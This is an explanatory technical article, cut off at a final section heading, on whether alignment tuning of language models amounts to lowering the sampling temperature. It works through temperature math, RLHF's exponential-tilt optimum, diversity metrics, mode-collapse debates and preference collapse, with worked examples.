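# Is alignment tuning equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature?

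## Temperature, alignment tuning and what it would mean for them to be equivalent

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. Chat assistants run on models that have also gone through alignment tuning, which covers several ways of training a model towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The result is a tuned model, which researchers also call an "aligned", "chat" or "instruct" model.

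Tuning makes answers better and also more alike. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for a summer trip destination in the United States. Over repeated attempts, a base model may name many places, while its tuned counterpart often names the same one.

Lowering the sampling temperature has similar effects. Temperature is a number that a user sets when sampling text from a trained model, and moderate values below 1 tend to make the text more coherent and less varied, without further training. This similarity suggests that the two operations might be equivalent, with alignment tuning doing little more than lowering the temperature. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "equivalent" means.

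### Sampling and token temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Teaching slides from Stanford University reduce the procedure to two steps: compute the probability of each possible next token given everything so far, then draw one token from that distribution. The two steps repeat until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its n tokens:

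p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Token temperature, written T, acts between the two steps. It raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p(w)^(1/T)

Here v is one candidate token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software usually gets the same result by dividing the network's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities.

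Suppose a prompt asks for a European capital and the model assigns probability to only three tokens: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divide each by their sum, 0.46, to get the first column below. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so we take square roots instead.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
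| Paris | 0.783 | 0.600 | 0.473 |
| Rome | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.334 |
| Oslo | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.193 |

The three cities are in the same order in every column, but the gaps between their probabilities change. The odds of Paris against Rome are 4 to 1 at T = 0.5, 2 to 1 at T = 1 and about 1.4 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. As T grows, the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary become more equal, including those in the tail, the many tokens that the model gives very small probability at a given step.

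*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of temperature with samples from a small model of news text. At T = 2 the syntax breaks down. At T = 1 the sentences are grammatical but often incoherent. At T = 0.7 they read like ordinary news copy, and at T = 0 the model produces the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

### What alignment tuning does to a base model

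Changing the temperature leaves the network as it is, whereas alignment tuning changes its weights, and with them the next-token probabilities in every context. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the classic recipe. Contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn higher reward, while a penalty with weight β discouraged departure from the reference model, which is the model as it was at the start of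 this step. The ideal solution is an exponential tilt, which raises or lowers each answer's reference probability according to its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

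Current pipelines chain these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) takes an open base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as a variant that replaces the learned reward model with a rule-based checker. Comparing a base model with the final model therefore measures the combined effect of several stages. In RLHF, the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model, not the base model, so a result about the reinforcement-learning stage alone may not hold for the whole pipeline. It is also unclear which stage narrows the output most. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that the effect of each stage varied with the training recipe and model size.

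### Measuring quality and diversity

Researchers measure quality by having human raters, a second language model or a reward model score individual answers, then averaging the scores over many answers. On tasks with a checkable solution, they can count correct answers instead. Diversity is a property of a set of answers, normally ones that a single model gives to the same prompt. Researchers commonly use three kinds of diversity measure.

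Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, draw ten answers per prompt and measure how much they vary in wording (lexical diversity) and in meaning (semantic diversity). For lexical diversity, they score each answer against the other nine with BLEU, a measure of overlap in word sequences, and subtract the average score from one. For semantic diversity, they use a separate network to convert each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and average the cosine distance over all 45 pairs.

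Neither number measures how many different answers the set contains. Clustering is a way to estimate this. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human label on 79% of the remaining 100. The diversity score is the number of distinct clusters among k samples, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88 in ten. Because the classifier errs on about one pair in five, small differences are hard to trust, but the gap between base and tuned models is large. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per open-ended prompt from Llama-3-8B and from its tuned version, and clustered them with the same method. The base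 model averaged 8.13 clusters and a reward of 1.28, while the tuned model averaged 2.58 clusters and a reward of 7.62.

The choice of diversity measure can change the direction of a result, so a claim that a method "restores diversity" means little unless it specifies which kind. Wang and colleagues note that their tuned model did well on lexical diversity partly because high temperatures produced long, low-quality sequences, which share few words with other text. It also matters which answers are compared. Sumita and colleagues cite work by Guo, Shang and Clavel, who measured diversity across answers to different prompts and found that instruction-tuned models had more lexical variety but less semantic variety than their base models.

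### The quality–diversity curve

At each temperature, a model has one quality score and one diversity score. Plotting these scores across a range of temperatures gives a quality–diversity curve. Comparing two models' curves is fair because it shows which model has higher quality at the same level of diversity.

Caccia and colleagues introduced the temperature sweep to settle a similar dispute. Several groups had trained text generators adversarially, against a second network that tried to tell generated text from real text, and had reported better samples than ordinary language models produced. Caccia's team suspected that the adversarial models had a lower "implicit" temperature. They ran a synthetic test in which a known program produced the training data, so they could score samples by how likely that program was to have written them (lower scores are better). The published adversarial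 models scored between 6.91 and 8.74, against 9.40 for an ordinary model at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved the ordinary model's score to 5.50. Over the full sweep, ordinary models beat the adversarial models the team tested at every level of diversity.

The Llama-3 figures above are ambiguous in the same way. One model is higher in diversity and the other is higher in quality, which could happen if both lie on a single quality-diversity curve or if tuning has raised the curve. Only a temperature sweep can distinguish the two cases.

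Researchers often condense a curve to one number. *Control the Temperature* (2025) reports the area under it, and Sumita and colleagues use the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that points on the curve dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. A single number can hide the fact that two curves cross, so that one model does better when variety matters and the other when it does not. The prompt format is another source of error. In Sumita and colleagues' experiments, a tuned Qwen 2.5 model scored below its own base model in translation and summarization. They say this is probably because all models received plain text, without the chat formatting that the tuned model depends on.

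### Three meanings of "equivalent"

**Same distribution.** The most demanding claim is that tuning only sharpens the base model's probabilities. In its strict form, sampling the base model at a single temperature T₀ reproduces the tuned model's probabilities in every context. If T₀ is 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 in the base model become 4 to 1 in the tuned model, and odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. A looser form requires only that tuning keep the base model's ranking of answers.

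Both forms are false if tuning makes an answer that is unlikely under the base model more probable than one that is likely. Many developers of tuning methods hope for this. Rafailov and colleagues write that they would like a coding assistant to favour high-quality code even where such code is rare in the training data. Lowering the temperature would instead make a model's rare outputs rarer. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts, and none matched fine-tuning on both the share of valid outputs and the fit to a target distribution. However, the fine-tuning aimed at calibration, not human preference, and at least one of the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result shows a limit of temperature but does not establish what alignment tuning does.

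Token temperature preserves the order of candidate tokens at each step, but it can change the order of whole answers that are longer than one token. This is because it renormalizes the probabilities at every step, and an answer's probability is the product of those steps. Single-token choices, such as a letter in a multiple-choice question, avoid this problem and give the cleanest test.

The weaker **same-curve** claim is that a base model sampled at a lower temperature and a tuned model have equal quality at equal diversity, even if their answers differ in content. For example, the two models could recommend quite different holiday destinations. If this claim is true, plotting quality against diversity for each model across a range of temperatures should give curves that overlap wherever they cover the same range of diversity.

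A gap in quality at matched diversity would refute the claim if it persisted under a different diversity measure and a fair choice of prompt format. Further training can shift a model's quality-diversity curve, not only move the model along it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares two reinforcement-learning methods on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, each sampled at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. At both sizes, the method that rewarded diversity as well as quality gave a better curve than both the standard method and the model before this training. But the starting models were already tuned, so the experiment doesn't compare a tuned model with a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

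If tuning only lowers the temperature, raising the temperature should reverse it. A tuned model sampled at some temperature above 1 should then match the base model in both variety and quality. Under the strict same-distribution claim, this must hold because successive temperatures multiply, so a model that behaves like its base at T = 0.5 returns exactly to the base when sampled at T = 2. In the table of capitals, taking the square roots of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022 and normalizing them gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, up to rounding. The looser ranking claim doesn't guarantee reversibility, because tuning might sharpen the distribution far more in some contexts than in others, and then no single temperature would reverse it everywhere.

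If raising the temperature makes a tuned model's text worse than the base model's before its variety reaches the base model's level, that would be evidence against reversibility. A tuned model that reached the same variety at higher quality would also refute the claim, since some effect of the training would have remained at the higher temperature. The experiment has to include temperatures above 1, and some tests do not. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) draws ten answers to each of 200 questions from the tuned model Qwen3-14B-Instruct and concludes that no decoding strategy can undo the loss of variety. The mean number of clusters was 3.58 at the baseline of T = 1 and 2.96 at T = 0.7. It was 3.40 and 3.55 under two settings of top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one. All three alternatives to the baseline narrow the distribution, so they would not be expected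 to increase variety.

There are three views of what tuning does, and they imply different results on these tests. The first is that tuning only sharpens, moving probability towards answers that are already likely under the base model and adding no outside information about quality. The second is that tuning reweights answers by a reward, so an unlikely answer can overtake a likely one if its reward is high enough. The third is that tuning sharpens over whole answers, towards a power distribution (the base model's whole-answer probability raised to a power and normalized once), which token-by-token temperature cannot reproduce.

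## The view that tuning only sharpens what the base model already prefers

According to the sharpening view, a base model can already produce the answers of a good assistant, and tuning only makes them more likely. People who want sensible text from a base model usually lower the temperature, and tuning would make the effect permanent. Supporters can add that tuning is brief compared with pretraining, so it is more likely to select among existing abilities than to create new ones.

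### The forum debate on mode collapse

A 2022 post on an online forum for AI safety research described oddly uniform outputs from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed instructions, and compared them with outputs from davinci, an older base model. When asked "Are bugs real?" at T = 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal reply every time, often with a probability above 99% on individual tokens. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci produced a fairly even spread, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. In a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the lawyer kept walking out when the plot had barely begun. The post called this "mode collapse", a term from research on adversarially trained generators.

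One commenter replied that much of this was intended. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability for "yes" is 80%. A good assistant should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. The commenter suspected that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give its temperature-zero answer wherever it can. They argued that multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a constant, which is what lowering the temperature does, would carry over to new prompts in much the same way. They allowed that tuning must be slightly more sophisticated, because it avoids some of the faults of text sampled at T = 0.

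The post rejects this explanation. The tuned model's ranking of random numbers looked unrelated to the base model's, although 42 often ranked high in both. When a sentence in the middle of the tuned model's reply about bugs was rewritten and the model continued from there, it often reached almost the same final sentence. The post reports nothing similar in the base model, even at low temperatures. However, the bug example was less extreme than it looked. A commenter who tried the question on its own found that the evasive opening had a probability of only about 36%.

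The post attributed the narrowing to RLHF, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI's documentation later described supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This method used no reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still relied on human judgement, because labellers' ratings determined which outputs the model learned to imitate. The narrowing could therefore still reflect information about quality from outside the base model.

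In 2023, Conjecture, the AI safety company where the first post's author had worked, published a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The reply tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across several random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy (a more even spread of probability over the options) than the two tuned models. The post suggested that RLHF's penalty for departing from the reference model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, had limited the narrowing.

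The most interesting result for the sharpening view came from the story about the lawyer, when Conjecture ran a version of that prompt on davinci at T = 0.3. Of the ten completions listed, six had somebody leave, three repeated endlessly and one did neither. An ending that had looked like a product of tuning therefore also appeared in an untuned model at a low temperature, which suggests that the ending was already likely under the base model. But ten completions is a small sample, and the post gives no rate at T = 1, so the effect of the lower temperature is unclear. Commenters also pointed out that the true base of both tuned models was code-davinci-002, not davinci. The repetition also shows that a base model at low temperature has faults that tuning can remove.

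Another commenter objected to measuring next-token entropy at all. OpenAI researchers had once trained a model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. The wording could still vary a great deal before the ending, so the entropy at each token might look ordinary even though every story ended the same way.

### How much tuning narrows the output

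Later work measured the narrowing on many more prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that diversity across samples fell under RLHF, a result that *LLM Probability Concentration* treats as its closest precedent. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers at T = 1 to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The answers formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base Qwen3-14B and 3.58 for the tuned version. All ten fell into a single cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and on 28.5% for the tuned one.

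The size of this gap depends heavily on the set-up. The test stopped every answer at 40 tokens and grouped answers by the pairs of adjacent characters they shared, not by meaning. On a subset of 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens took the tuned model from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Part of that rise occurred because longer texts tend to score lower on this kind of overlap. On the full set of 790 questions, the tuned model's answers formed a single cluster 40% of the time when grouped by character overlap and 79% when grouped by embeddings, because many answers differed in wording but not in meaning.

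Other models narrowed much less under the same test. A chain of models built on Mistral-7B went from 9.28 clusters at the base stage to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO. The Tulu 3 chain, built on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 9.46 to 9.02, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If tuning is equivalent to lowering the temperature, the size of the reduction varies widely between recipes, and for Tulu 3 it would be close to zero on this measure.

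*LLM Probability Concentration*, by Yang, Li and Holtzman, looks at the same narrowing inside the answer. Its measure is the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. The exponential of an entropy converts it into a number of equally likely options, so a fair choice among four gives exactly 4. The branching factor spreads this number over the length of the answer:

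B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. If a model has four equally likely answers of two tokens each, B is the square root of 4, or 2. B is the same whether the model has four options at the first token and one at the second, or two options at each.

The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt at T = 1 and top-p of 0.9. Their main tests covered Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on five tasks, ranging from exam questions to story writing and random strings. Tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The difference could be much larger at the start of an answer, where, for example, a base model had a branching factor of 12 and its tuned version had 1.2. Among the Llama models, tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt complexity did.

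The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the start of the text with random tokens and let each model continue. The branching factor jumped, then declined again in both. They conclude that a model narrows its options as it conditions on more of its own text, and that tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper. This fits the sharpening view fairly well, since tuning strengthens a tendency the base model already has.

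### Steering a base model with a tuned model's words

The narrow paths behind a lower branching factor could come from tuning or from the base model. *LLM Probability Concentration* proposes that they already exist in the base model and that tuning mainly steers the model onto them through stylistic words such as "Sure". This proposal builds on Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis, that tuning may only teach a model which of its existing formats to use with people.

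To test this, the researchers let the base model Llama-3-70B write most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Because the tuned model was much smaller, any effect should come mostly from the style of its words rather than from superior knowledge. After a few insertions, most of them near the start of the answer, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly into the narrow range typical of tuned models.

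This is probably the best evidence that a base model contains the narrow continuations, but it is weaker evidence that tuning only sharpens. The researchers take the early insertions as a sign that the helper's words had low probability under the base model. Lowering the temperature would make such words rarer, so it would not normally lead the base model to produce the same text. The base model can have narrow continuations after "Sure" without being likely to write "Sure" itself. Many other distinctive openings, such as the first line of a recipe, would presumably narrow the continuation too.

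### Sharpening without an outside reward

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) offers a computational explanation of how sharpening can improve a model without adding information. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A model may therefore assign its highest probability to an excellent answer and still rarely produce it. In that sense it is better at evaluating answers than generating them, and training can close the gap by using the model's own evaluations as the reward.

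The simplest version of the theory sets the reward for an answer to the logarithm of its probability under the starting model:

r(y) = log p(y | x)

One algorithm draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on the results. Another uses the RLHF objective, whose ideal solution is the exponential tilt p(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β), normalized over all answers. With this particular reward, exp(r(y)/β) equals p(y | x)^(1/β), so the solution becomes:

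π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

This is a power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. If β = 1, training squares the probability of every whole answer and normalizes, as sampling at T = 0.5 does for each token. The answers keep the same ranking, and as β approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. RLHF can therefore do pure sharpening, provided the reward comes from the model itself. Huang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling, which works token by token, as a heuristic for this sharpening of whole answers.

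Their guarantees depend on several assumptions. The starting model must give the best-rated answer a reasonable probability, which they call coverage. If that probability is one in a thousand, a method that learns by sampling and scoring needs about a thousand samples to find the answer. They prove that, in the worst case, every method of this kind needs more samples as coverage gets worse. A version of the reinforcement-learning algorithm that explores deliberately can avoid this when the family of models has a helpful structure. The network must also be able to represent the distribution it is being trained towards. The reinforcement-learning version also requires the most likely answer to be more probable than every other by some fixed factor, called a margin. Without a margin, the difference in reward between the top two answers is too small for training to separate them reliably.

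A model can be useful without becoming perfectly sharp. If one answer has more than half of the total probability, choosing the most likely token at every step will always produce it. All the other answers together have less than half, so no competing token can be more likely at any step.

This view depends most on the assumption that the most probable answer is also a good one. On reasoning problems, choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples beat ordinary sampling at T = 1 for every model and task tested. But accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, when the starting model was weak or when the most probable answers were short and left out the reasoning steps. The most probable answer to an open-ended request may well be short and bland too.

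These results also may not apply to base models, because every model in the experiments had already been fine-tuned in some way, and most were standard instruct models, even though the theory calls its starting point a "base" model. The earlier tuning may have put good answers at the top of the ranking. The theory shows that a model can improve by sharpening alone under certain conditions, but not that ordinary alignment tuning works this way, since developers normally train on demonstrations and preferences from outside the model.

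### Why narrowing alone does not settle the question

Any training that concentrates probability reduces entropy, whether or not the favoured answers were likely before. In the earlier example of three capitals, sampling at T = 0.5 raises Paris to 0.783 and cuts Oslo to 0.022, which lowers the branching factor of this one-token answer from 2.45 to 1.81. If training instead gave 0.783 to Oslo and 0.022 to Paris, the branching factor would also be 1.81, even though the model's least likely answer would have become its most likely one. Cluster counts would not distinguish the two cases either.

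*LLM Probability Concentration* reports exam results showing that a base model and its tuned version can be about equally narrow, as measured by branching factor, and still differ in how often they are right. On science and mathematics questions, with both models sampled at T = 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, the Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 54.0% and its tuned version 63.0%, with branching factors of 1.35 and 1.31. Under the same settings, the Llama-3-70B pair looked nearly equivalent. The base model scored 78.0% and the tuned version 78.5%, with branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28.

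The timing of the narrowing also fits poorly with a pure sharpening account. In one open training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 2.17. If the fine-tuning examples share a style, learning that style will narrow the model's output, even if the base model rarely used it. Work by Lake and colleagues suggests that tuned answers may also combine information from several base answers into one longer response, which the base model might seldom write as a whole.

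A direct test would check how the base model ranked the tuned model's most likely answers. The forum post came close to this with its random numbers, whose order seemed to have changed, and its author reported the same mismatch with code-davinci-002, the more likely base. The overtrained model with its wedding parties is a clearer case of a changed order. No ordinary base model would rank a wedding as the most likely ending to every story, so the reward determined which endings gained probability.

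## The view that tuning reweights answers by reward

The reweighting view starts from cases like the wedding parties, in which a reward overrides the base model's ranking. In this view, tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. The standard RLHF objective has an exact solution of this form, so we can work out when reweighting and lowering the temperature give the same result.

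### Deriving the optimum

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward of answer y, π_ref the reference model and π the model in training. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

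It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Both terms of J are averages over the answers of π, so they fit into a single sum. Taking β outside and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β) gives

J(π) = β Σ_y π(y) log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The numerator inside the logarithm is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

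π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z does not depend on π and the divergence is never negative, so J is largest when the divergence is zero. That happens only when π equals π*, the exponential tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the identity to describe this kind of training as an attempt to match the target distribution π*.

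Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective.

### The tilt as Bayesian updating

The tilt has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalizes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If β = 1 and r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would accept answer y, the tilt is the distribution of the reference model's answers, given that the reader accepts them.

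On this reading, the penalty is useful because without it the best model would put all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several answers if they tie. Korbak and colleagues regard that as a failure even when the reward is perfect. They acknowledge that someone who asks for a translation may want only the best one, but they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

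Lowering the temperature is an odd update in these terms, because it adds no new information about the answers. A sequence temperature of 0.5 squares the prior, which counts the model's existing probabilities twice, as if they were new evidence.

The Bayesian reading also separates the target distribution from the method of reaching it. The simplest way to sample from a model updated to avoid offensive text is to draw answers from the original model and discard the offensive ones, which requires no training. A tilt therefore differs from a temperature change in using outside information about quality, whether that information enters during training or decoding.

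### When a tilt equals a temperature

A sequence temperature τ gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(1/τ). For the tilt to produce the same distribution, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) must be proportional to π_ref(y)^(1/τ). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β (1/τ − 1) log π_ref(y) + c

The constant c can differ from prompt to prompt because it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The factor in front of the logarithm must be the same for every prompt, or each prompt would need its own temperature. So a tilt is equivalent to a change in temperature only if the reward is the reference model's log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant. In the self-rewarding method of Huang and colleagues, the scale is 1.

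*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this log-likelihood the model's "self-reward" and relates it to accuracy on tasks with right and wrong answers. Sharpening slightly further makes a correct answer more likely if correct answers have a higher average self-reward than incorrect ones, and less likely if they have a lower one.

Saying that tuning is a tilt rules out very little, because almost any tuned model π is exactly the optimum for the reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make a tilt produce a chosen target. The reweighting view therefore has content only if it includes the claim that the reward carries information that the reference model's own probabilities lack.

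In principle, a researcher could test that claim by plotting log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) against log π_ref(y) for many answers to one prompt. If tuning amounts to a single sequence temperature τ, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/τ − 1, and the slope is the same for every prompt. Scatter around the line would show that something other than the reference model's likelihood had changed the probabilities.

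### An example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers with base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2. The base model is also the reference model. The table compares lowering the temperature with reweighting by reward at two strengths. The last column shows the stronger reweighting at a higher temperature.

| | Reward | Base | Base cooled to τ = 0.5 | Tilt, β = 1 | Tilt, β = 0.5 | β = 0.5 tilt heated to τ = 2 |
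|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.186 | 0.048 | 0.129 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.268 | 0.304 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.091 |
| Answer D | 2 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.343 | 0.660 | 0.476 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

We compute the β = 1 column by multiplying the base probabilities by exp(0), exp(1), exp(0) and exp(2), which gives 0.400, 0.815, 0.200 and 0.739, and then dividing by their sum, 2.154. Answer D moves from last place to second and answer A falls from first to third, whereas a sequence temperature would keep the answers in their original order.

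The tilt more than doubles the average reward, while the entropy falls only from 1.28 to 1.27 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). So a tilt can improve the answers without making them noticeably less varied. Cooling reduces the variety in this example, and it also lowers the average reward from 0.50 to 0.37 because the base model gives the best answer least often.

The penalty keeps the probability spread out. At β = 1, a model that always gave answer D would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged base model scores 0.50, and the tilted model scores 0.77.

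Whether one answer overtakes another depends on the strength of the tilt. Answer y passes a more likely answer y′ once

r(y) − r(y′) > β log(π_ref(y′) / π_ref(y))

D overtakes A when β is below about 1.44 and overtakes B when β is below about 0.91, so B leads at β = 1 and D leads at β = 0.5. When β is above about 3.5, all four answers keep their original order. Because a weak tilt also preserves the ranking, an unchanged ranking does not show that tuning only lowered the temperature.

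Answers with equal rewards distinguish tilting from cooling more clearly. A and C both have a reward of 0, and the odds between them stay at 2 to 1 under both tilts. Cooling to τ = 0.5 changes those odds to 4 to 1. In a real model, one could look for pairs of answers that raters consider equally good and check whether tuning widened the odds between them.

### Why heating does not undo a tilt

Raising the sequence temperature of a tilted model to τ takes every probability to the power 1/τ:

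π*(y)^(1/τ) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/τ) · exp(r(y)/(βτ))

Raising the temperature weakens the reward's effect, as a larger β would, but it also flattens the reference model's distribution by the same factor. In the table, sampling from the β = 0.5 tilt at τ = 2 gives the reward exactly the strength it has at β = 1. The result differs from the β = 1 tilt because the reference probabilities enter as square roots. Answer D has probability 0.476, compared with 0.343 under the β = 1 tilt, and the odds of A against C are about 1.4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

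No single temperature can recover the base model, because that would require removing the reward while leaving the base probabilities unchanged. As the temperature rises, the probabilities of all four answers approach 0.25. D remains the most likely answer at every finite temperature, even though the base model gave it the lowest probability.

In a model that writes long texts, the base model's preferences include those for grammatical sentences and for words that belong together. A temperature high enough to remove the reward's influence would also weaken these preferences. This argument concerns sequence temperature. Token temperature adds a further distortion through renormalization.

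### Why practical tilts look like extreme cooling

The weak tilt in the example barely changed the entropy, but many tuned models give nearly the same answer every time, partly because developers use much smaller values of β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range and work out the effect of such values when raters disagree.

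Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′. The standard reward model, called Bradley–Terry, sets the difference in reward to the log-odds of that preference, log(p/(1 − p)). Inserting this into the tilt gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer y to y′, the preference odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent 1/β is 10, so tuning multiplies the reference model's odds of y over y′ by 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. If the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability, the tuned model produces y with a probability of 99.9999%. Even if the reference odds were 99 to 1 in favour of y′, the tuned model would produce y about 99.99% of the time.

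Small majorities become large ones in the same way. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference gives the preferred answer a probability above 98%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already described this effect as "preference collapse", noting that any preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99% at the same β.

Slocum and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, p becomes the share of people who like an answer best, provided a single set of rewards can represent everyone's rankings. They imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the tuned model would recommend the leading policy more than 99.99% of the time.

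Judged by the number of distinct answers, this looks just like sampling at a very low temperature. In a sense it is, but the temperature applies to the raters' preferences, which are raised to the power 1/β, while the reference model's probabilities keep their original strength. If the reference model is evenly split between two answers, lowering its temperature leaves the split at 50/50, whereas reweighting by reward can make one answer nearly certain.

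Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this loss of diversity, while Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving diversity. The two positions are compatible because removing the penalty would make the collapse complete, and a small β nearly removes it. At β = 1, the exponent on the preferences would also be 1, and the tuned model would reproduce the 80/20 split if the reference model were neutral.

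The near-certainty is a fault if raters disagree because their values or tastes differ, since the tuned model then erases the minority's preferences. If raters mostly make mistakes, amplifying the majority removes noise, as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues accept that some amplification can help for this reason, and report a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the preference data they used. The exponents hold only if the reward model has learned the preference odds correctly. *On the Algorithmic Bias* notes that real reward models often have not, in which case β may partly recalibrate the reward.

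### Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong

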